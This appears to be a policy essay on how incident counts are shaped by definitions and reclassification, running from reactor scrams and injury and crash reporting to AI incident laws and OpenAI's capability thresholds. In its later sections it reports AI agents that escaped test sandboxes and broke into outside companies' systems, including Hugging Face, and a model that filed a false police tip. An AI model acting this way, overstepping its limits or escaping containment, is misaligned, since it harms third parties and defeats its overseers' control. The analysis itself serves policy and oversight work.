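|---|---|---|
| Oconee, 2004: power rose unexpectedly because of a software error, and the control system inserted rods until the reactor shut down | No | The rods moved at normal speed |
| Salem, 2003: operators tripped the reactor after a control rod dropped during tests | No | The chain reaction had already stopped sustaining itself |
| Several plants, 2003: a regional blackout caused scrams | Yes | The rules had no exemption for grid failures |
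| A plant due to scram at 25 percent power in a planned shutdown: operators did so at 28 percent after a mistaken report of failing equipment | Yes | The scram came before the planned level |

Turkey Point's operator asked for an exemption from the threshold between green and white, and Grand Gulf's operator asked for a one-time exemption for scrams connected with an upgrade of the plant's turbine controls.

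Here, reclassification happens in public. In the Salem case, for example, the archive records both the inspectors' argument for counting the event and the company's argument against it. By contrast, an IEP team's file rarely contains an opposing view, and no regulator rules on it. However, an operator has little reason to question a ruling that already favours it, just as the California schools that had passed had little reason to search their files for errors. The archive can therefore show how the NRC settled disputes, but not how many events operators and inspectors both wrongly left out.

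### When the counted event is a precaution

The operators who scrammed at 28 percent acted cautiously on the information they had, and their scram was counted. When the indicators were new, industry representatives had warned that counting manual scrams might make operators hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000). A commissioner replied in NRC (2000) that the people who developed the indicators had not expected counting to deter operators meaningfully, and that plant owners disagreed among themselves.

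For six months, the NRC tested an alternative that counted unplanned shutdowns, defined as those completed within 15 minutes of the first step to reduce the nuclear reaction. NRC (2002) reports that the 13 plants in the trial recorded the same eight events under both definitions. But when staff reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000, they found 13 that plants would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have restored six of them to the count, but nobody found a workable one for the other seven.

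The new indicator also did not fix the original problem, because shutting the reactor down by hand would still add to the count. The NRC kept the old indicator.

Neither document describes an operator who delayed a scram, so the effect remains a plausible concern. It would be hard to detect, because there is no scram to investigate when an operator hesitates and the problem passes. If hesitation were common, automatic systems might start a growing share of scrams, although better equipment could also change that share.

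The trial did find missing events in a related indicator, which counted scrams where the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. At past rates, the trial plants would have had about 2.4 such events in six months. They reported two under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although both events should have counted under either. The NRC blamed the wording, so an unclear rule can evidently cause under-reporting even when no one is trying to improve a figure.

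The NRC later replaced that indicator with one for "scrams with complications", which has also caused confusion. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, written for NEI, says the new indicator accounted for four of the eight questions submitted since 2022 and asks the NRC to drop it. Riti argues that every such scram is already in the main count and that inspectors follow up all scrams. Both points are fair, but the main count gives a smooth shutdown the same weight as one in which the cooling water supply failed, so without the indicator the published figures would no longer distinguish between them.

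### Are reactors safer?

*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that the annual number of scrams since 2020 has averaged about half its 2000–2004 level. Most of this drop is probably real improvement, because scrams are hard to conceal from inspectors who work at the plant, and operators must also report them under separate regulations. Over the same 25 years, the annual number of "accident sequence precursors" fell by about 60 percent. These are events or equipment failures that the NRC judges to have raised the risk of a serious accident, and its criteria for them have stayed fairly constant. Thirteen reactors closed in that time, but King reports essentially the same trends per reactor.

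King also reports that inspection findings serious enough to rate above green have been about 70 percent rarer since 2015 than before. This figure is less convincing because part of the drop came from the NRC's changes to its security thresholds.

King used these trends to support changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. The NRC adopted a leaner inspection programme in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Inspectors also verify the indicator data, so shorter inspections could make the good figures less reliable.

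### Days away and light duty

US employers must record a work injury if it leads to time off, restricted work, a transfer to another job or medical treatment beyond first aid. *Restricted Work Due to Workplace Injuries* (Ruser and Wiatrowski, 2013) describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts non-fatal cases into those with days away from work, those with only restricted work or a job transfer, and all others.

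Suppose a warehouse worker strains her back on Tuesday. If she stays at home on Wednesday, the injury is counted as a days-away case. If her employer gives her desk work on Wednesday and she never misses a day, the same injury is counted as a restricted-work case. If she needs only first aid and returns to her usual job, it is not counted.

An employer that offers an injured worker desk work saves money because it avoids paying compensation for lost wages. It also gets a lower days-away rate, which it can show to customers. But desk work doesn't lower the rate that combines days-away cases with cases of restricted activity or job transfer. *The Growth in Cases with Restricted Activity or Job Transfer* explains that BLS called the combined group "lost workday cases" until 2002 and has since called them cases with "days away from work, restricted activity or job transfer". The federal safety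 agency has used the combined rate to choose workplaces for inspection, so an employer worried about inspectors gains more from recording an injury as first aid than from offering desk work.

Ruser (1999), in *The changing composition of lost-workday injuries*, documented a large shift in lost-workday cases from those with days away from work to those with only restricted work. BLS's *Injuries and illnesses with lost workdays declining* (1998) puts the share with only restricted work at 17 percent in 1990 and 36 percent in 1997, so the share with days away fell from 83 to 64 percent. Even if the number of lost-workday cases had stayed the same, that change would have reduced days-away cases by 23 percent.

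Ruser reports that all recordable injuries and illnesses fell by a fifth, from 8.9 per 100 workers in 1992 to 7.1 in 1997. A shift between categories can't explain a fall in the total, so either fewer people were getting hurt or sick, or employers were recording a smaller share of cases.

BLS lists several possible causes of the shift to restricted work, including milder injuries due to better safety programmes, more complete reporting, and financial incentives to bring people back on limited duties. Only the incentives resemble strategic reclassification, and only partly, because doing useful desk work is different from resting at home and may speed or slow a worker's recovery. But if an employer has her sit in the break room so that she counts as present, almost nothing changes except how her case is classified.

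Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) checked what Michigan employers had reported to BLS for 1999 to 2001 against workers' compensation claims and several other sources. They estimated that the federal survey missed between 61 and 68 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Some of the missing cases may not have met the federal recording rules, and others may have been reported but not matched because of a misspelled name, but these cases would have to be very common to explain most of the gap.

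The Michigan estimate is evidence of under-reporting, not of movement between categories. It doesn't refute the downward trend, because a survey that misses the same share of cases every year can still show a real decline. A researcher would need to find workers who received compensation for lost days but whose employers logged only restricted duty to prove reclassification.

### Reporting crashes of automated cars

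In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated features. NHTSA replaced that order in August with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which treats Level 2 systems differently from those at Level 3 and above. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises. A system at Level 3 or above does the driving itself, at least in some conditions.

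Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains the rule before its latest revision. A company had to report a crash on a public road involving a driving system at Level 3 or above if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and the crash caused any injury or property damage. A Level 2 crash had to be reported only if it was more serious, for example if it set off an air bag.

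NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes involving vehicles with Level 3 automation or above.

| Crash | Level 2 | Level 3 or above, before June 2025 | Level 3 or above, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped bumper, nobody hurt | Not reported | Reported | Reported only if the damage is large enough |
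| Air bag deploys | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Air bag deploys, but the driver had switched the system off 40 seconds earlier | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The 30-second window prevents a company from calling a crash human error because its system handed control back to the driver a moment before impact. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels half a mile in that time. But the window also includes crashes in which a person had been driving for 25 seconds and made a mistake, so the total is not a count of crashes that automation caused.

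A system's level depends heavily on how its manufacturer intends people to use it. A company can therefore keep minor scrapes out of the count by calling a system Level 2, even if the car drives no differently. But the company must then tell owners to keep watching the road, and it can't plausibly call a driverless taxi Level 2. The incentive to use the label this way is therefore strongest for capable systems in cars that still have a driver.

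Damage estimates leave more room for discretion. If the minimum is $1,000, for example, a repair that a company's own garage prices at $950 falls below it. Bunching would be hard to detect because companies need not report crashes below the minimum to NHTSA. A researcher with only the federal data could look for unusually few crashes just above the minimum, but would need insurance or repair records to find an excess below it.

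Companies are also required to report only the crashes they know about. A manufacturer whose cars send back data after every impact will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Ranking the two by reported crashes would make the manufacturer with better information look less safe.

The 2025 changes will lower the totals even if the cars crash just as often. NHTSA explained in a 2026 notice that several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information about it. Suppose companies file 120 reports on 100 crashes, with two reports for 20 of them. Removing the duplicates leaves 100 reports. If 25 of the crashes also fall below the damage minimum, 75 reports remain, more than a third fewer for the same 100 crashes.

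Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to report. A company can also report a crash but omit the worst part. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, $1.5 million for incomplete reports of a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had categorized the crash correctly, so checking the categories alone would not have exposed the omission.

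### California's disengagement reports

In 2014 California began requiring companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report their *disengagements* every year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed and the automation switched off, or if the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Routine takeovers, such as those to park for lunch, did not count.

The company had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements. Google explained that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and that engineers used a simulator to work out what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. This method is reasonable, but a company that reported every time a nervous driver took over would have looked much less safe with identical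 cars.

The state attached no penalty to a high total, but it published the reports, and journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Those rankings compared companies that counted disengagements differently and drove in different conditions, from quiet suburbs to crowded city streets. The reports covered only testing, so a company's total could fall when it moved cars into commercial service.

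A test driver who knows that each takeover will hurt the company's ranking has a reason to delay taking over, much as a reactor operator has a reason to delay a scram. California's definition reduced this incentive by excluding routine takeovers, but it still counted the most important ones.

### Why regulators leave out minor events

A regulator with a fixed number of staff can miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. If an analyst can read 50 reports a day and 1,000 arrive at once, the report of a fatal crash may go unread for 20 working days. NEI gives a similar reason for the reactor indicators, which are meant to focus effort on what most affects safe operation. In FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), NHTSA's chief counsel also presented the 2025 amendment as a way for developers to spend less time on unnecessary process.

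The backlog is a strong reason to sort reports by severity but a weaker reason to discard the minor ones. The amended crash order does some of both. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, so reports of scrapes above the damage minimum no longer draw attention away from reports of deaths. Scrapes below the minimum are no longer reported.

Some of the lost reports would have been useful. Twenty scraped bumpers at the same kind of junction may reveal a steering fault before it kills someone, and NEI acknowledges that power changes may give early warning of serious events even though the changes themselves pose little risk. A regulator could ask for a monthly tally of minor crashes by type and location, without a full report on each. The tally would take companies little work and would let analysts see whether crashes just below the damage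 minimum become more common after the minimum takes effect.

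## Rules for counting AI incidents, and what a cap would do

A law on AI incidents first has to define which events it covers, because they are harder to recognise than car crashes. An AI system can wrongly deny someone a loan, give bad medical advice or break into a computer network. A *serious incident* is an AI-related event severe enough that a particular law or code requires someone to report it.

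Definitions of an AI incident differ, and most are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

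### Two reporting duties in Europe

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring and some safety components of products. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 55 applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Under both articles, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

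- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or harmed people across several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A company partly controls the date on which it becomes "aware", just as a reactor operator partly controls the date on which it discovers a fault.

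In September 2025 the European Commission invited comments on how to apply Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, including when the harm comes through a person's decision. If an AI tool misreads a scan and a doctor therefore chooses the wrong treatment, the patient's injury counts. Harm that results from a user's own unexpected error does not count, so a provider can keep an event out of the count by blaming the user.

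The draft also sets severity tests. A condition that puts someone in hospital can be serious harm to health. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, which is €1,000 for a machine that cost €20,000. An infrastructure disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, so a three-day power cut that engineers fully repair would not qualify unless it also caused one of the other harms.

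The clause on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious", but the draft would similarly limit reporting to large-scale, significant interference with rights. The draft's stated reason is that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action. But scale becomes visible only when someone adds up the cases. If 500 employers each reject two qualified applicants because of the same biased software, no employer sees more than two, and the provider may be the only one able to see all 1,000.

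Developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, lists the code's deadlines. They match those in Article 73, but the code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one.

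### In force, with little to apply to

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act just before it was due to apply. The rules that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the date that Holistic AI's consolidated text of *Article 113* gives for any provision without a special date.

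Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the reporting duty as applying since August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes compliance for such systems as deferred until 2028. The later date makes more sense, since a company can hardly be required to report under a classification that has no legal effect.

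Providers of many older systems may never have to report incidents. The high-risk rules will not apply to a hiring tool first sold before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly, and copies sold after that date are also exempt. Only systems meant for public authorities have a fixed deadline, in August 2030. A provider could therefore avoid reporting duties by describing a substantial redesign as a minor update. This would be *strategic reclassification* of the product instead of the incident.

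The same regulation gives providers some influence over whether a product component is high-risk. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and features meant only for convenience or efficiency do not qualify. But the definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger people, so presenting lift door software as a convenience would not help a manufacturer if faulty doors could crush someone.

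The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the postponement did not affect it. The Commission could not fine developers of these models until a year later, so two well-known incidents in July 2026 happened when the duty was in force but fines were not yet possible.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computation. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

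*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By the paper's account, a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below all of these limits. The only incident that counts without any harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and this does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

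New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Amendments agreed with the governor brought its definitions close to California's.

| Rule | Harm required | Causal link | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Any of the four outcomes above | Direct or indirect, and reasonably likely | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU code for general-purpose models | The same, or a serious cybersecurity breach | Reasonable suspicion is enough | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Only if they involve such a breach |
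| SB 53 | Injury or damage from stolen weights, injury from loss of control, or a catastrophe | Harm must result from the event | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Only deception of the developer |
| RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | 72 hours | Close to SB 53 |

Under all four, the company involved decides first whether an event meets the definition. A regulator can challenge that decision only if it learns of the event another way, such as from a victim, a journalist or an employee. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for technology workers to report violations, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

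Congress has passed no equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, which would create a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the state definitions would still matter. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders. That would give developers more reason to prevent such actions, but also more reason to describe one as something a user had asked for.

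### One incident or many

SB 53's thresholds apply to a single incident, and Gomez and colleagues found no rule for adding related incidents together. Suppose one fault injures 20 people on each of three days. If the company counts this as one incident, the 60 victims exceed the threshold of 50, but if it counts three incidents, none of them does. A threshold for each incident therefore gives a company a reason to split events, while a limit on the total number of incidents gives it a reason to merge them.

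The EU's rules for financial firms deal with this by requiring them to add up computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues used the same idea in an eight-step procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten documented cases. The procedure escalated five, flagged two for information sharing and discarded three. One of the five was the mass creation of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate it alone.

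The trial shows how grouping can change a result, but it is weak evidence that the procedure works. Gomez and colleagues both designed the steps and judged the cases. They report that the deepfake case passed the severity step, which requires a 4, although it scored no higher than 3 in any single category of harm. The procedure had no rule for combining categories, so another assessor might have discarded the case.

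Public databases also have to decide how to group events and reports. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit cases, files several news reports about one event under a single incident number. If a similar event has the same cause and involves the same system, its editors can list it as a "variant" of the existing incident instead of giving it a new number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects incidents from news reports automatically, so its total depends on how accurately software groups articles about the same event.

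Both approaches are reasonable, but neither total measures how often AI causes harm. A million deepfakes may count as one incident, while two minor chatbot errors that made the news count as two. Wei and Heim add that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. All of the databases are likely to lack failures that only the developer can see.

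### Counts without a measure of use

Even a perfect count of incidents is a poor measure of risk without data on how much people use the systems. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that reported harms could double in a year because the systems fail more often, because reporting or detection has improved, or because people use AI twice as much. If a company's agents cause 40 incidents in 10 million sessions one year and 80 in 40 million the next, the count doubles but the rate halves, from four per million sessions to two.

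Use is easiest to measure for automated cars, because companies can record the miles driven. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how many deepfakes people make or how many job applicants AI rejects. For health care, Santoro lists three possible measures of use: system outputs, clinicians' decisions in response to those outputs, and patient encounters that involve AI in any way.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. Suppose a hospital records 12 harmful outcomes in a year, and its AI tools produce 600,000 outputs, contribute to 60,000 decisions and take part in 6,000 encounters. The rate is one harmful outcome per 50,000 outputs, per 5,000 decisions or per 500 encounters.

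| Measure of use | Number | Harmful outcomes per million |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 600,000 | 20 |
| Decisions | 60,000 | 200 |
| Patient encounters | 6,000 | 2,000 |

A company that reports a rate therefore has two numbers it can manipulate. If the rate is per output, the company can halve it by adding enough trivial outputs to double the total, which doesn't help patients. The number of decisions is harder to inflate because a clinician has to respond to each one, but most health records do not yet show which decisions involved AI.

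Some harms are hard to count because they have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure is not evidence that ChatGPT caused the problem in any of them, and a regulator could not reasonably open an incident file for each person. They suggest monitoring the rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This method could still miss a slow, steady harm if the rate was already too high when monitoring began.

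### Anthropic's disclosures as a test

In late July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By September it had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged the models reckless but found no attempt to conceal what they did.

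In October Anthropic reported another kind of event, a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

The table applies each definition to the facts Anthropic disclosed.

| Definition | Break-ins during tests | False police tip |
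|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet | No, for the same reason |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, without serious harm |
| SB 53 | No sign of the required harm or deception | No |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| OECD | An incident if it harmed the companies, otherwise a hazard | Probably a hazard |
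| Gomez and colleagues' procedure | Yes, if the developer lost control | Perhaps, as a near miss |

How EU rules treat the break-ins depends on two unsettled questions. One is whether a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes an attack by a model on someone else, or only an attack on the model or its developer. The other is whether the AI Act covers what a model does in a company's own tests. In October 2026 the EU was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had also hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

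Most of the legal argument so far has concerned OpenAI, whose models escaped a test in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the EU. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the EU AI Act required one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the event was reportable but that similar events in future may not be.

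Anthropic's legal position is less clear from the public record. Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents before announcing them publicly, and Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary. The officials did not say whether Anthropic had filed a formal serious incident report. No regulator appears to have published a view on how to classify the false tip.

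Both companies told regulators about events they may have had no duty to report, which a company that cared only about a low count would not do. The false tip is better evidence of candour than the break-in, because the police had apparently treated the tip as ordinary spam, while a company whose model has broken into someone else's network has to expect the victim to notice. Even so, both companies were closely watched, and no penalty depended on the number of incidents at the time.

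The break-ins also show that a count depends on what is treated as one incident. Anthropic referred to four incidents. A regulator might record fewer by counting causes, if one misconfiguration led to several of the incidents, or dozens by counting every unauthorised login.

### A hypothetical limit of five

The laws described above don't cap the number of AI incidents that count against a company or in an official total, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for such a cap. The closest things to one are severity thresholds, which leave out minor events, and the EU's permission to group similar incidents in one report. The following example is therefore hypothetical.

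Suppose a developer has 12 events in a year, of which two are serious, four moderate and six minor. A faulty test environment caused six of them (one serious, two moderate and three minor), and a bad software update caused three (one moderate and two minor). The other three, one of each grade, are unrelated.

A regulator could publish at most five incidents per company, or it could sanction any company with more than five. The table compares the results under different ways of counting the same 12 events.

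| How the events are counted | Serious | Moderate | Minor | Total | Published, at most five | Sanction above five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each event separately | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 5 | Yes |
| Test environment events merged | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| Update events merged as well | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Minor events left out, nothing merged | 2 | 4 | – | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| The same, with one moderate event regraded as minor | 2 | 3 | – | 5 | 5 | No |

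The published figure is five in every row, and it would also be five for a company with exactly five events or with 50. If the developer improved its safety and had only six events the next year, the public would see no change. As with the capped penalty described earlier, the figure would give the company no reason to prevent or hide a sixth event.

The effect of the cap would depend largely on which five events the regulator published. If the company chose them, it could pick five minor ones and leave out both serious ones. If the regulator took the first five of the year and the events came once a month, nothing after May would appear. Publishing the five most severe would be better, since readers would see both serious events and three of the moderate ones, but they still wouldn't know about the other seven.

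When the limit triggers sanctions, the developer has much more to gain from how events are classified. Merging the events from each of the two faults reduces the total from 12 to exactly five, so the developer avoids the sanction. The merging may be honest, because the developer did have five separate causes to fix. But 12 things still went wrong, and filing fewer reports doesn't help anyone they harmed.

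Merging events also requires choosing a grade for the merged incident. In the table, each merged incident has the grade of its worst event. If it had the most common grade among its events instead, both merged incidents would be minor, and the number of serious incidents would fall from two to one even though nobody had reassessed the serious event.

When the regulator leaves out minor events, the developer has six incidents that count, and it can get down to the limit by grading just one moderate event as minor. Under the draft EU guidance, for example, that grade might depend on whether repairs cost slightly more or less than 5 percent of the purchase price. The New York teachers who marked exams also changed results mainly where one more point was enough.

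A sanction at six would also make it risky for companies to look for old problems. A company with five known incidents that searched its logs and found a sixth would be worse off than one that never searched. A regulator could reduce this risk by not counting incidents that companies find and report themselves, but then it would have to decide which ones they would have reported anyway.

### Sorting reports without discarding them

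The best argument for some limit is that regulators have little time. The Commission added 38 people to its AI Office in summer 2026, and they have to supervise companies from start-ups to OpenAI. Under the EU code, a company files an initial report, about five updates and a final report for an incident that takes five months to resolve. If all 12 hypothetical events took that long, grouping them by cause would reduce the number of documents from 84 to 35.

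Duplicate reports add to the work. One company may develop a model, another may build an agent with it, and a third may run the agent, so one failure can lead to three reports. The AI Act already reduces some duplication. Medical devices have their own reporting system, so under Article 73, providers of AI in these devices will need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Providers that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models will report to the AI Office, which will pass the information to national authorities.

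But duplicate reports can be useful. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7 percent that had already come from other sources. The regulator would have lost those details if it had discarded repeat reports of the same collision.

Grouping related reports deals with most of the workload without a cap. A regulator can give them one case number and one investigator while keeping each event in the record. For the hypothetical developer, the regulator could publish 12 events (two serious, four moderate and six minor) from five causes, along with the number of hours the developer's agents had run. Staff could read the two serious reports first and the minor ones later.

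Separate totals would not stop companies from lowering grades, but they would make the changes easier to notice. If the developer regraded a moderate event as minor, the totals would change from four moderate and six minor to three and seven, and the event would remain in the record for a reviewer to check. If minor events did not count, the event would disappear. Reviewers could regularly examine a random sample of minor events, including those from companies with few serious ones.

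The main drawback of a full public record is that it may discourage companies from volunteering information. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from accidents and hold companies responsible for them, because fear of punishment deters people from reporting. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, separate from its compulsory reports. An AI regulator could similarly publish severity totals for harmful incidents while letting staff report near misses in confidence.

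Such a record would also require more work from companies than current laws do, since most near misses and minor events do not have to be reported now. A short entry giving the date, system, suspected cause and grade would usually be enough. For the six minor events in the example, a developer could write these entries in far less time than six full investigations would take, and a regulator could see from them that three of the events came from the same test environment as a serious one.

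## AI capability categories and compute thresholds

A model can come under extra safety rules before it has caused any incident. Its developer may judge that it has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a company policy or a law requires extra safeguards. Or the model may exceed a numerical threshold, such as a set amount of training computation, sometimes combined with a minimum revenue for the company. A capability judgement resembles an IEP team's decision, since the developer gathers the evidence, applies the definition and bears the cost if the model qualifies. Measuring computation is closer to taking a head count, so most disputes are about what to include.

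### How OpenAI chooses what to track

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a test for choosing categories. OpenAI now tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

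- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three capability categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

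OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Requiring risks to be measurable can therefore keep a grave risk off the main list.

OpenAI removed persuasion from both lists, arguing that it did not meet the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems needed solutions across society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought persuasion should at least have stayed a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

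OpenAI added manipulation back 13 months later, in a different document. OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how the company complies with California law and the EU code of practice. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It sets three risk tiers for each of the first three but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Because manipulation has no threshold, adding it made the list longer but didn't change how OpenAI would classify any model.

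The legal document also sets a lower minimum for harm than the voluntary one. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a capability that might kill 500 people in one attack could fall under the legal document but not the voluntary one.

### A model reaches the top level

OpenAI first applied the 2025 framework to o3 and o4-mini, and judged both to be below High in all three categories. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model called Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

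OpenAI applied the definition it had published in 2025 almost word for word, so it did not redefine the category when a model reached it. It also announced the possible rating before it was sure, instead of hiding a bad result. Such an announcement may benefit a company by advertising a very capable model, but OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

The consequences of the rating were less settled. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting it in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

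OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller work. It then judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Outsiders can compare Astra's test results with a definition from 2025, but they have no standard from that time for judging the safeguards.

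OpenAI may also require weaker safeguards for a model, without changing the model's rating, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

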